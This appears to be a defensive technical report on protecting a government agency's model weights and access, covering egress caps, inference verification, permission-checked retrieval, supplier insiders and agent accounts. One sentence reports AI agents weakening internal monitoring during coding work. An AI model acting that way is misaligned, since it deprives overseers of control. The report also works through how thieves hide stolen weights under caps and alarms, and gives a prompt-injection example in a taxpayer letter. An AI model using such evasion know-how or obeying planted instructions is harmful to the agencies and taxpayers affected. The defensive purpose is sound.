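An intruder who gets past the tax agency's encryption and can read the fine-tuned weights in the inference server's memory still has to get 800 GB out of the building. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system, can make this very slow because the weights are much larger than the model's answers. An answer of a few paragraphs takes up about 2 KB, so the weights are the size of 400 million answers.

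Without a limit, a 10-gigabit network connection, a common speed for servers, could carry the whole file in about 11 minutes. With a limit, the thief's route through the network matters much less. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they broke in.

### How long a theft takes

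The time depends on three quantities:

time = (file size ÷ compression) ÷ stolen rate

Compression is the number of times smaller the thief can make the file, and the stolen rate is how much stolen data gets out each day. Take a busy public service that runs a secret model of 800 GB and sends 10 million answers a day:

10 million × 2 KB = 20 GB a day

If the network lets out nothing beyond those 20 GB, a theft takes this long:

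| What the thief uses | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All of the traffic | 800 GB ÷ 20 GB a day | 40 days |
| 1% of the traffic | 800 GB ÷ 0.2 GB a day | 4,000 days, or about 11 years |
| 1% of the traffic, after tenfold compression | 80 GB ÷ 0.2 GB a day | 400 days, or about 1.1 years |

The 40-day theft is unrealistic, because the thief would have to replace every answer with stolen data and users would complain within minutes. A careful thief would hide the data inside ordinary-looking answers and collect it through accounts that look normal. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hidden data can make up at most about a tenth of a text, and assumes that a thief could control no more than 0.2% of a large service's users without attracting attention. By those figures, 1% of the traffic is a generous allowance for the thief.

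A slow theft also gives the defender more time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day, which makes the thief's chance of finishing:

(1 − daily chance of detection)^days

If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, the thief finishes a 40-day theft 96% of the time, a 400-day theft 67% of the time and a 4,000-day theft 2% of the time. If better monitoring raises the daily chance to 1%, the 400-day theft also succeeds only 2% of the time. A cap therefore protects an agency much more if the agency examines its traffic.

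### Where to set the cap and the alarm

A cap has to leave room for busy days, and a thief can use that room. If the public service normally sends 20 GB a day and the cap is 30 GB, a thief can send an extra 10 GB a day without changing any of the service's answers. After tenfold compression, the theft would take eight days. To avoid an alarm set at 22 GB, the thief could send only about 2 GB extra a day, and the theft would take 40 days. The service could also set alarms for each account and each destination, since a thief has to collect the data somewhere.

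The cap has to cover all the servers together. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe an attack in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights at the same moment. The attack would be over before anyone could respond, and no single server would have sent much. A leak over days or weeks gives a security team time to step in, and if it takes several years, the model may no longer be worth stealing by the end. Such a long delay protects a developer's newest model more than it protects a model fine-tuned on tax records or intelligence reports, which can stay sensitive for decades.

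Limits on outgoing traffic protect small models much less. At 0.2 GB a day, a model of 8 billion parameters (16 GB) takes 80 days to steal, or eight days after tenfold compression. If an agency keeps its fine-tuning changes in a separate 1 GB file, that file takes five days to steal even without compression. The tax agency's model is large, but anyone can download the original Trinity Large, so a thief needs only the differences between the two versions, which probably take up far less than 800 GB.

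A quiet network has an advantage here. Suppose that 5,000 officials each ask the tax agency's assistant 20 questions a day:

5,000 × 20 × 2 KB = 0.2 GB a day

A thief who used all of that traffic would need 11 years to copy out the weights, or 1.1 years after compressing them tenfold. If the agency set its alarm at 1 GB a day, five times the normal level, false alarms would be rare. But the cap has to apply to traffic leaving the inference server. Email, video calls and file transfers would send so much data through the agency's internet connection that an extra gigabyte would go unnoticed there.

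An intruder who controls the server can switch off a limit on outgoing traffic that runs on it, so the limit belongs in separate hardware, as in RAND's SL4 benchmark.

A cap of this size does not protect small secrets. A million tax records of 2 KB each come to 2 GB, which an attacker could send out in ten days at 0.2 GB a day. The agency still has to protect its logs and training data in other ways.

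### How small a thief can make the weights

Operators often compress weights to a half or a quarter of their size to run a model more cheaply. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress them by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, because the thief can spend time and money restoring the model afterwards. At a factor of 100, a thief using 1% of the public service's traffic would need 40 days to steal the 800 GB model, instead of 11 years.

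The evidence for the upper end of that range is thin. Brown and colleagues tested the restored models' answers only on models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller one lost 1.6 percentage points on a general-knowledge test at 16-fold compression. The larger one fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly tenfold, although it also got much less training to restore it. The higher factors come from measuring the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model without testing its answers. Ten is a reasonable factor for rough planning, but an agency with a very sensitive model should check whether its cap would still work at 100.

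The type of output a service sends matters as much as compression. Brown and colleagues considered a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, compressed 32-fold, and a thief who controls 200,000 accounts. Their figures imply that stealing the weights would take about 188 days through text alone, less than four days if each user also receives one image a day, and about four and a half hours if half an hour of speech is added. They suggest running the language model on separate servers from the programs that produce images and sound, and strictly limiting the connection between them. The language model then needs to send out only text, even when the user receives images or sound.

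Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that change the weights themselves:

- Extra training can make weights harder to compress, but only by 3–10%. A 400-day theft would take 440 days at best.
- A server can rearrange the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues showed a cheap way to undo this for one layer. Rebuilding a whole model proved much harder, but a defender should not count on that.
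- A forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights, can record which server a copy came from and when. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second, and the full record was still readable after further training.

They consider the watermark the most promising of the three because it requires few resources and is fairly robust, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The watermark does not prevent theft, but if a stolen model turns up, the agency can use it to find out which copy leaked and look for the weakness there. Each watermarked copy has slightly different weights and therefore different hashes, so the agency needs a separate signed manifest for each one.

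### Compressing the answers

Defenders can compress outgoing text, just as thieves can compress weights. A program can use a language model's next-token predictions to store likely text in very few bits, and someone with the same model can then rebuild the text exactly.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations. A general model with 7 billion parameters compressed the text to 18% of the size it would take up as a plain list of tokens. Versions fine-tuned on particular subjects, such as programming or business, compressed it to about 10%, including when software chose the version from the user's prompt alone.

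If the public service's answers shrank to a tenth, its cap could fall from 20 GB to 2 GB a day. A thief using 1% of that would need:

80 GB ÷ 0.02 GB a day = 4,000 days

The tighter cap would cancel out the thief's tenfold compression. It helps most against a thief who sends raw data in place of answers. A thief who hides data in believable text could never fill the 20 GB, because such text can hold little hidden data.

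A second machine outside the cap has to turn the compressed answers back into text. Both machines must calculate exactly the same probabilities, because even a tiny rounding difference can garble the rest of an answer. Compression also takes extra computing power. For an internal assistant that sends 0.2 GB a day, the reduction in traffic would hardly justify the added complexity and computation.

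Shorter answers allow an even lower cap. When the researchers asked a model to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the compressed text was 3–4% of the original size. Such rewording is fine for mathematics, but a tax office might not want software to reword a legal explanation before it is sent.

Rinberg and colleagues' most extreme design lets the large model send out only a few bits per question. A small model outside drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, the large model answers them, and the small one revises its draft. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. Much of the gain came from the small model checking its own work, since on the easier tests it did about as well when it answered its own questions. The tests used mathematics, science and programming problems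 with clear correct answers, so the results are little evidence of how well the design would work for tasks such as drafting letters.

### Recomputing the answers to find hidden data

A cap limits how much traffic leaves but doesn't show whether an answer contains stolen data. Inference verification can help detect such data. A separate, trusted server recalculates a random sample of answers and looks for words the model would not have produced.

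This is possible because a model's choices are less random than they look. The server picks each token with random numbers that it generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed should get nearly the same answer. In the method that Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose:

1. A gateway records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. The verification server picks answers at random, in a way that an intruder can't predict.
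3. It runs each prompt and finished answer through its own copy of the model and works out how likely each token was, given the seed.
4. It flags unlikely tokens, and the security team investigates if there are too many.

Machines round numbers slightly differently, so the match is never perfect. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could reasonably have come out differently. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide data in those tokens.

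The researchers tested models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. They calculated that, with the largest model, a thief who stayed within what the verifier accepts could use less than 0.5% of the information in the answers to carry out weights, making theft at least 200 times slower. In their example, a service with a 1 TB model sends about 1 TB of data a day, so a thief would need more than 200 days instead of one. For the public service described earlier, a thief who controlled every answer would need 8,000 days instead of 40, or 800 if the weights were compressed tenfold.

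Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of results. The difference is important if the rate applies to single tokens, as their set-up suggests. An honest answer of 500 tokens would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one flagged token at a rate of 0.01%, and over a 99% chance at 1%. In either case, staff cannot investigate every flag, so they have to look for unusual totals by user, server or day. The researchers leave the choice of totals to each security team, because the best choice depends on how a thief spreads the data.

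Checking an answer takes a third to a fifth as much computing as writing it, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. Checking a sample of answers is usually enough. If 1% of the public service's 10 million daily answers carried stolen data, checking 1% of all answers would catch about 1,000 of them a day and add well under 1% to the total computing.

The main expense for a small agency is hardware, since verification for an 800 GB model needs another eight GPUs. The agency also has one more copy of the weights to protect. Its standby server could do the checking at night, but an intruder who broke into both servers could then hide the theft. The method depends on a trustworthy verifier and on logs that nobody can alter. It doesn't cover signals outside the text, such as the timing of answers. The researchers also did not test it with speculative decoding, a common way to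 speed up a model.

The same check can often also reveal a change to weights in memory, which a file check would miss, because altered weights tend to produce different tokens. If an administrator changed the running tax assistant to favour one firm's clients, the verifier would have a good chance of detecting the change once it sampled those cases.

### What Anthropic reports doing

Anthropic introduced "preliminary" egress limits in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft. The company hoped to lower the limits until it would be very hard for an intruder to take the weights before being detected, even from badly compromised systems. It also said that setting limits had forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which made it better at detecting other problems.

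Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the full report behind the announcement, calls the limits experimental and describes them as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, if that becomes necessary.

The limits were still in place in 2026. Anthropic listed them first among ten notable protections for weights in its February risk report. They appear again in its August report, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The August report has caveats on six of the ten protections, but the public version omits the caveats and does not identify the six. Neither the 2025 report nor the February one gives the size of the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

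Verification is at an earlier stage. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether answers to its customers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has revealed one rare, harmless error. Keri Warr, a co-author of both the verification study and the text-compression study, works at Anthropic, which may help explain why the company moved from research to a prototype within a year.

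Anthropic does not claim that these measures would stop a determined state. The security target in the February report excludes both state attackers with new techniques and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

### Ways around a cap

An egress limit restricts only data that crosses the network where the limit is enforced. Someone who can enter the server room can copy 800 GB to a portable drive, which takes less than 15 minutes at 1 GB per second, or simply remove the server's own drives. Brown and colleagues exclude this kind of theft from their calculations, as do the researchers who developed the verification method. Protecting against it requires encrypted drives, locked racks, disabled ports and searches at the door.

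Backups are a less obvious gap, because a nightly copy to another site might send 800 GB through an exception to the cap. A thief could redirect that copy or steal it at the other end. Copying a new version of the model to a second data centre creates the same risk. Most of these transfers are unnecessary, because weights do not change between updates. The tax agency can leave the weights out of its nightly backups and make one encrypted copy after each round of fine-tuning, with approval from two people and a temporary exception for a single destination. It should send the decryption key separately.

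An administrator who controls the limit could be bribed to remove it, raise it for one night, or add the thief's address to a list of exceptions that nobody has reviewed for a year. The people who run the inference server should therefore have no control over the limit, and any change to it should require a second person's approval and alert somebody else. Exceptions tend to accumulate even without bribery. In 2025, Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its own controls.

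An agency should also test the cap, as SC-7(10) requires for organisations that adopt it. Staff can try to send out a harmless file of several hundred gigabytes, first quickly and then slowly, and record how much gets through before someone reacts. They can then use the result as the stolen rate in the formula.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of what a model can do without having its weights through distillation, which involves sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. The copy usually performs worse than the original, but it may be good enough for the rival's purposes.

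No practical cap on outgoing data prevents distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in programming, hacking or biology. At 2 KB each, 10,000 answers total 20 MB, a thousandth of what the public service sends in a day. Transcripts of long tasks would be larger, but still far smaller than the weights. Inference verification does not help either, because the answers are genuine model outputs.

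Defenders can look at the pattern of questions instead. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic recommends using software to detect such patterns and checking more strictly who opens an account. An internal government assistant is easier to monitor than a service open to the public because every account belongs to a known member of staff, and an official who asks 10,000 questions in a week will stand out.

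Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training other models. By default, Anthropic shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens many of the passages that the main model writes between steps when it uses tools. Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on the resulting transcripts. The benefit to the copier fell clearly in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the measures as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

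Anthropic expects that stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. An agency that makes its assistant harder to copy by querying it should therefore check its egress limit at the same time.

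## Who may use, administer and inspect a running model?

Encryption and egress limits mainly protect against unauthorized people. But 5,000 officials, a few administrators, a supplier's engineers and several programs log in to the tax agency's assistant with valid accounts every day. Any of them could misuse that access, and so could an intruder who steals one of their accounts.

### Four kinds of access

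People need access to a running model for four purposes, and few of them need more than one or two:

- Asking questions is all that most officials do. Each has a personal account, logs in with a smart card and a PIN, and reaches the model only through the assistant's web page.
- Changing the configuration or the system prompt affects every user at once. A few named people can do it, and each change needs a second person's approval.
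- Reading logs exposes other people's questions and the taxpayers' details in them. Security staff routinely see who did what and when, but not the text.
- Reaching the weights lets someone copy or alter the model. Nobody needs to do this on an ordinary day, so the agency gives this access to programs instead of people.

For the tax assistant, the roles might look like this:

| Role | Asking questions | Configuration and system prompt | Logs | Weights |
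|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax official | Yes | No | Own conversations | No |
| Prompt editor | Yes | Proposes changes | No | No |
| Approving official | Yes | Approves changes but cannot write them | No | No |
| Server administrator | No | Installs approved software | Technical faults only | Encrypted files, without the key |
| Key manager | No | No | Requests for keys | Keys, without the files |
| Security analyst | No | Reads it | Activity; full text with a second person's approval | No |
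| Outside assessor | On a test copy | Reads it | A sample | Reports of hash checks |
| Supplier's engineer | No | One repair at a time, under supervision | The fault in question | No |
| Inference service | Not applicable | Reads it | Writes entries but cannot read them | Reads them |
| Fine-tuning program | Not applicable | No | Writes entries but cannot read them | Reads and writes a new version during a training run |

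The table's limits on the server administrator are the hardest to enforce. Without confidential computing, someone who controls the operating system can read the server's memory and can usually stop the logging program. The server should therefore send each log entry immediately to another machine on which the administrator has no account.

A small agency can't assign a different person to every role, so one official can hold several, as long as nobody both writes and approves prompt changes, manages both the encrypted files and the keys, or runs both the server and the log store.

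Access rights that were correct at the start also go out of date. NIST expects people and programs to need different access at different points in a model's life. The fine-tuning program's account, for example, could easily still have access to the tax records a year after the training run. An expiry date on the permission solves this, because the access then ends unless someone asks for it again.

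### Two-person approval and zero trust

Suppose that the accountancy firm bribes the prompt editor instead of an administrator. The editor adds one sentence to the system prompt, telling the assistant to treat the firm's returns as low-risk. With two-person approval, the change goes through these steps:

1. The editor submits the new prompt, and a program shows the approving official exactly which words have changed.
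2. The official asks why the prompt names a particular firm, and rejects it if there is no good answer.
3. If the official approves, the program runs the agency's test questions on a test copy.
4. The program installs the new prompt and signs an updated manifest. The editor has no account that could do this directly.

Two-person approval works only if the second person reads the change. An editor could hide the sentence in a long rewrite and submit it when the reviewer is rushed, so small changes are safer than large ones. NIST's catalogue has a control for such approvals, AC-3(2), but none of the baselines includes it, so the agency would have to add it through tailoring.

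Emergencies need an exception because the administrator on duty may have to act alone, for example if the assistant starts giving dangerous advice at night. The agency can keep an emergency account that sets off an alarm at every login, and have someone else review its use the next morning.

The agency also has to decide which machines may send requests to the model. Under zero trust, the system checks each request against the identity of the user or program, the state of the device and the agency's rules, even when the request comes from inside the agency's network. Older networks tended to trust anything inside them. With zero trust, the inference server would reject requests from a payroll server in the next rack, for instance, if the payroll server had no account there. Inference software may accept any request that reaches it until staff change its settings, so they should check this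 before the first user logs in.

### Searching files on an official's behalf

Officials soon want the assistant to answer from the agency's own files. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model uses these passages only for that answer, and its weights do not change.

The obvious mistake is to give the assistant a single account that can open every file. A clerk who may not open a taxpayer's file could then ask the assistant about it, and the search program would find it. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", meaning a program with wide powers that someone with narrower powers gets to act for them. Permission-checked retrieval avoids the problem:

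1. The clerk logs in, and the assistant receives a token that proves the clerk's identity.
2. The assistant passes the question and the token to the search program.
3. The search program looks only through files that the clerk may open.
4. The passages it finds go into the prompt, and the model writes an answer.
5. The log records which files it used.

The system checks permissions before the model receives anything, so rewording the question cannot bypass the check. If a clerk moves to another office, the agency changes one permission, and the change applies to the next search. If the agency deletes a file, the assistant can no longer quote it.

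Suppliers to US defence agencies promote this design. Brian Raymond, the chief executive of Unstructured, says in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* that it limits analysts to data for their job function. Job function is too coarse a rule for the tax agency, because two officials with the same job may handle different taxpayers, and one may have to stay away from a relative's file. The search program has to check whether each official may see each file, which the agency's case system probably does already.

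Search indexes and saved answers can undo the protection. An index is a converted copy of the files that a program can search quickly, and it is as sensitive as the originals. Many indexes also hold a copy of the permissions. If the index refreshes only at night, an official removed from a case in the morning can still ask about it all afternoon. And if the assistant stores answers to common questions to save computing time, it might give one official an answer based on another official's files.

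Even careful file-by-file permission checks cannot prevent every leak. *Permit* (2026) points out that information can leak through wrongly classified files and retrieval errors, and that a model can combine or infer facts that no single passage states. For example, an official might be allowed to see each regional office's list of planned audits, but an assistant that reads all the lists at once could work out which industry the agency is about to investigate. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation should decide whether a user may see such a combined answer. NIST has not answered the question yet. For now, the agency can cap how many files one question may draw on and keep the most revealing collections out of the search.

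### Asking the model to keep a secret

The fine-tuned assistant is a harder case, because its weights may contain parts of a million tax records. The agency could use the system prompt to tell it who is asking and what that person may know, but *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) states that current language models have no built-in mechanism for such fine-grained control.

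*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow access rules included in their input. The study used two public collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and gave every database four roles. One role could read everything, another only some tables, a third only some columns of each table, and a fourth almost nothing. The model received a question, the user's role and the rules, and had to write a database query or refuse. In a second set-up, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules.

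GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made these errors without worked examples in its prompt:

| Test | Questions it should have refused but answered | Refusals that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Spider, one step | 29% | 9% |
| Spider, separate check | 14% | 11% |
| BIRD, one step | 24% | 35% |
| BIRD, separate check | 5% | 23% |

A separate check helped in most cases, but on Spider, a DeepSeek model answered 13% of the forbidden questions with the check and 8% without it. Longer and more complicated rules made every design less reliable.

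The models in these tests were small, and today's would surely do better. Even the best result in the table would be poor for access control, though. The 5,000 officials ask 100,000 questions a day. If 1% of those questions touched on something the person may not see, and the model answered 5% of them:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 50 leaks a day

An official who wants a particular answer can also keep rewording the question. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time.

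Klisura and colleagues scored the models against correct answers from an ordinary program, which compared each query with the list of permitted tables and columns. An agency can use such a program directly, and unlike a language model, it gives the same verdict every time.

That option is unavailable once the facts are in the weights, which have no table or column names to check. A filter on the answers could catch names and taxpayer numbers but would miss a description that identifies someone without naming them.

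### Separate models for separate groups

If an agency has to train on restricted data, it can train a separate model for each group of users. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes one design, PermissionedLLMs, which groups records that require the same credentials and fine-tunes the model separately on each group. The changes from each fine-tuning go into a small file called an adapter, which the server adds to the shared original model when someone with the matching credentials asks a question. A program selects which adapter to load, so access control works as it does for files.

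Suppose the tax agency has 12 regional offices whose officials may see only their own region's records. Twelve full copies of the model would take up 9.6 TB (12 × 800 GB). Twelve 1 GB adapters would take up 12 GB, and one set of GPUs could serve everyone.

The difficulty comes with people who belong to more than one group. If officials can work for any combination of the 12 offices, the number of possible combinations is:

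2¹² − 1 = 4,095

The agency could not train an adapter for each. Some researchers combine adapters while the model runs, but Klisura and colleagues note that these methods often assume clear boundaries between groups and still require someone to maintain all the adapters.

| | Permission-checked retrieval | One adapter per group | One fine-tuned model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces access | A program, for each file | A program, for each group | The model's own refusals |
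| Can two people in a group see different records? | Yes | No | Not reliably |
| Effect of deleting a record | Next search or index update | After retraining one adapter | After retraining the model |
| What the model learns | Nothing lasting | The group's facts and style | Everyone's facts and style |
| Main weakness | Wrong or outdated permissions, and combined answers | Overlapping groups | Any user may extract any record |

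For the tax agency, retrieval is clearly better. Its officials need facts about particular taxpayers, which change often and have precise permissions. Fine-tuning is more useful for teaching a model the agency's procedures and the tone of its letters, which the agency can do using records with the personal details removed. Under SI-12(2), a control that NIST may add to its overlay, organisations should minimise personal information in training. Separate adapters make sense where the groups rarely overlap and the model has to learn a whole field, as with two intelligence programmes whose staff are not allowed to see each other's work.

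### Prompts and answers as records

The assistant logs every exchange. At 100,000 questions a day and 250 working days a year, that is 25 million exchanges a year. If one in ten includes part of a taxpayer's file, the logs gain 2.5 million extracts a year, each stored with the name of the official who asked. Someone who read only the questions could still learn which companies the agency's investigators are interested in.

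The agency can't solve this by logging nothing. Investigators need the logs after a break-in, managers need them when a taxpayer challenges a decision, and the recomputing method that detects hidden data requires full prompts and answers. A useful log entry would contain:

- the official's identity, and that of any program acting for them
- the time, and the versions of the model and system prompt
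- the files that the search program retrieved
- the prompt and answer in full
- the random seed, if the agency recomputes answers
- any action that followed, such as a letter sent.

Most people who read the logs need only part of them. The agency can store the prompts and answers separately, under their own encryption key, and link them to the rest of the log by a number. A security analyst could then see that one account had asked 900 questions overnight without opening the text of any of them. To open the text, the analyst would have to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the system would log that too. Officials should be able to read their own conversations, but their managers should not be able to browse them, partly because staff who feel watched may take their questions to a private chatbot that the agency can't protect.

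The law partly determines how long to keep the logs. The US Federal Records Act covers information in any form that documents an agency's decisions and activities. If an official relied on an answer to reject a claim, the prompt and answer probably belong in the case file for as long as the rest of it, unlike a question about how to book leave. Agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved, so the tax agency needs a decision from its records officer before anyone sets the logs to delete automatically. The EU, by contrast, sets a six-month minimum for high-risk uses but no deadline in that rule for deleting the logs.

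Privacy law can also apply. If staff can look up log entries by a taxpayer's name, the log may be a "system of records" under US law, and the agency would have to announce it publicly. NIST lists PT-6, the control for such notices, among its possible additions for AI.

Old logs are useful for training the next version of the model because they show what officials ask. But training on unaltered logs would put every taxpayer's details in them into the model's weights, where the log store's strict permissions no longer control who can see them.

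### Suppliers' staff as insiders

Some employees of cloud providers and contractors can access a government's systems even though they don't work for the government. A supplier's engineer with access to an inference server is in practice an insider, and RAND's scale puts insiders in the same class as criminal gangs.

Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade, as ProPublica, an American news organisation, revealed in July 2025. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, just below classified. The department requires people who handle such data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, so Microsoft arranged for "digital escorts" with security clearances to stand between the engineers and the systems:

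1. An engineer in China took on a repair.
2. An escort in the United States joined a video call with the engineer.
3. The engineer described the job briefly and sent the commands.
4. The escort copied them into the government's cloud.

One contractor advertised the escort's job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The job required a clearance but listed technical skills only as desirable. The contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges with engineers in China each month. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said that escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He also said that such a script could disrupt only a limited set of systems, and that escorting at least provided a recording and a witness.

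Microsoft replied that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems", that it trained the escorts, and that an internal process called Lockbox reviewed requests for safety. Nobody has shown publicly that any engineers misused the arrangement, though ProPublica acknowledged that it is difficult to know whether any had. Microsoft also said it had told the government about the arrangement, but the security plan it gave the Defense Department did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers, according to a copy ProPublica obtained.

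The rules changed within months:

- In the week of the first report, Microsoft said it had stopped using teams in China for the department's cloud. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wrote that engineers from any foreign country should never have access, ProPublica reported.
- In September 2025, the department adopted a narrower rule. Foreign engineers may still work on its clouds if they come from non-adversarial countries. Escorts must be technically qualified in the system concerned, and logs must identify both people, the countries they come from, the commands they ran and the settings they changed, according to ProPublica.
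- In December 2025, the defence act for fiscal 2026 put the ban into law. It requires the secretary to prohibit direct or indirect access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to brief Congress by 1 June 2026 and yearly for three years after that, as ProPublica explains. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* identifies the provision as section 1692.

The word "indirect" matters because Microsoft's defence was that its engineers had no direct access. An engineer who dictates commands has almost as much control over the machine as one who types them. Stefanik's earlier House proposal, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, applied the ban even when a US citizen supervised the work.

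The requirement for qualified escorts may do more good than the ban, because an American engineer can also take a bribe, and only a supervisor who understands the commands has a chance of noticing. The case for the ban is that nationality is easy to check and Chinese law makes it hard for people in China to refuse a request from the security services. Qualified escorts are expensive. Indy Crowley, who presented the original plan for Microsoft, told ProPublica that staffing the federal cloud with US citizens would have made moving to it prohibitively costly.

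A repair to a GPU driver on an inference server can look harmless and still copy the memory that holds the weights. The new rules cover only the Defense Department, so the tax agency can't rely on them to prevent this. Microsoft has confirmed to ProPublica that it used a similar arrangement in GCC, another of its government clouds. A civilian agency therefore has to put its own terms in the contract. It could require the supplier to say where its engineers are, test each repair on a machine without agency data, and get the agency's approval before applying it to the live server. Under Lockbox, the reviewer is a Microsoft employee, so the supplier is checking itself.

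### Agents with accounts of their own

If the tax agency lets its assistant open cases and send letters, the assistant becomes an agent, and the agency has to decide whose account it uses. Letting it log in as the official it is helping is quick, but the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, compares this to giving another person your password. Every log then shows the official's name, so if a confidential file goes to the wrong taxpayer, investigators can't tell whether the agent or the official sent it.

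NIST's draft overlay applies least privilege to AI agents as well as people. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, October 2026) set out ten principles for agents' identities, after NIST's concept paper had drawn more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try.

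In practice, an agent working for an official should be able to do only what passes three tests:

allowed actions = those the official may take, that this agent may ever take, and that the task requires

Suppose an official has permission to read and close 300 cases. The agency lets the agent read cases and draft letters, but not close cases. The official asks the agent to reply to the taxpayer in case 41. The login system issues a token that names both the official and the agent, expires after 15 minutes, and allows the agent to read only case 41 and draft one letter.

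The taxpayer's letter might contain a hidden instruction to include the details of case 42. Even if the model followed it and requested the file, the case system would refuse, because the token does not cover case 42. Training the model to ignore such instructions is also worthwhile, but NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient."

Much of the technology already exists. Booth and colleagues list OAuth 2.0, a standard for tokens that grant limited rights, and SPIFFE, which gives programs identities that they can prove cryptographically. The tokens should replace long-lasting keys stored in configuration files, because anyone who finds such a key can use it.

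Asking an official to confirm every step protects less than it seems to. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article on a NIST post from August 2026, reports NIST's warning that people who see frequent requests start to approve them by reflex. NIST suggested that someone instead approve a "flight plan" of permitted actions in advance, and that the system stop an agent that departs from it. The tax agency could combine the two by letting the agent draft freely under such a plan and asking an official only before a letter is sent.

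An agency should keep an agent's log on a system where the agent can only add entries. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened internal monitoring during routine coding work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*), so agencies should give agents no control over logging.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not yet meet all ten principles. Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because nobody can list in advance everything it will need for an open-ended task. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to address this. A cautious agency would start its agent with permission to read and draft, review the requests the system refused, and add rights one at a time, each with a second signature, as for a change to the system prompt.

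## How do models run on classified and disconnected networks, and who controls them there?

A classified network carries secret information and has no ordinary connection to the internet, a separation engineers call an air gap. A military network may still link thousands of computers at distant bases over encrypted lines. A model on such a network can't send prompts to its developer, fetch a missing library or receive updates over the internet. Staff have to bring in everything the model needs, and the developer can't see what happens to the model afterwards.

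A developer that hands over its weights wants to keep them from the customer's staff and may want to rule out some uses of the model, while a government wants a model that nobody else can switch off. This conflict reached two US courts in 2026.

### Bringing a model across the gap

Suppose that an intelligence service wants to run Trinity Large on a network for Secret information. A careful transfer would go like this:

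1. The authorising official approves one version of the model for the network, along with the inference software, libraries and drivers it needs. The list has to be complete, because the server can't download anything later.
2. On a connected machine, staff download the files, check the publisher's signature and scan for malicious code.
3. They copy the files to a new drive, and a second person confirms that it holds nothing else.
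4. Staff scan the drive again at a separate station and connect it to the classified network. From then on the drive counts as classified and stays inside.
5. They compare the hashes with the signed manifest, install the model on a test server and try it out.
6. If the official accepts the results, staff move users to the new model and keep the old one in reserve.

The repeated scanning follows a 2008 incident in which malicious code from an infected flash drive spread through the US military's classified and unclassified networks.

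A one-way link, or data diode, can replace the drive. It is an optical cable with only a transmitter at the outside end and only a receiver at the inside end. Even an intruder who controlled the computers at both ends could not use it to take data out. The drawback is that the receiver can't ask for a damaged piece again, so the sender has to add spare data for repairs. At one gigabit per second, Trinity Large would take:

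800 GB × 8 bits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 6,400 seconds, or about 1 hour 47 minutes

With a fifth more data for repairs, it would take just over two hours. Approval and testing take far longer than the transfer.

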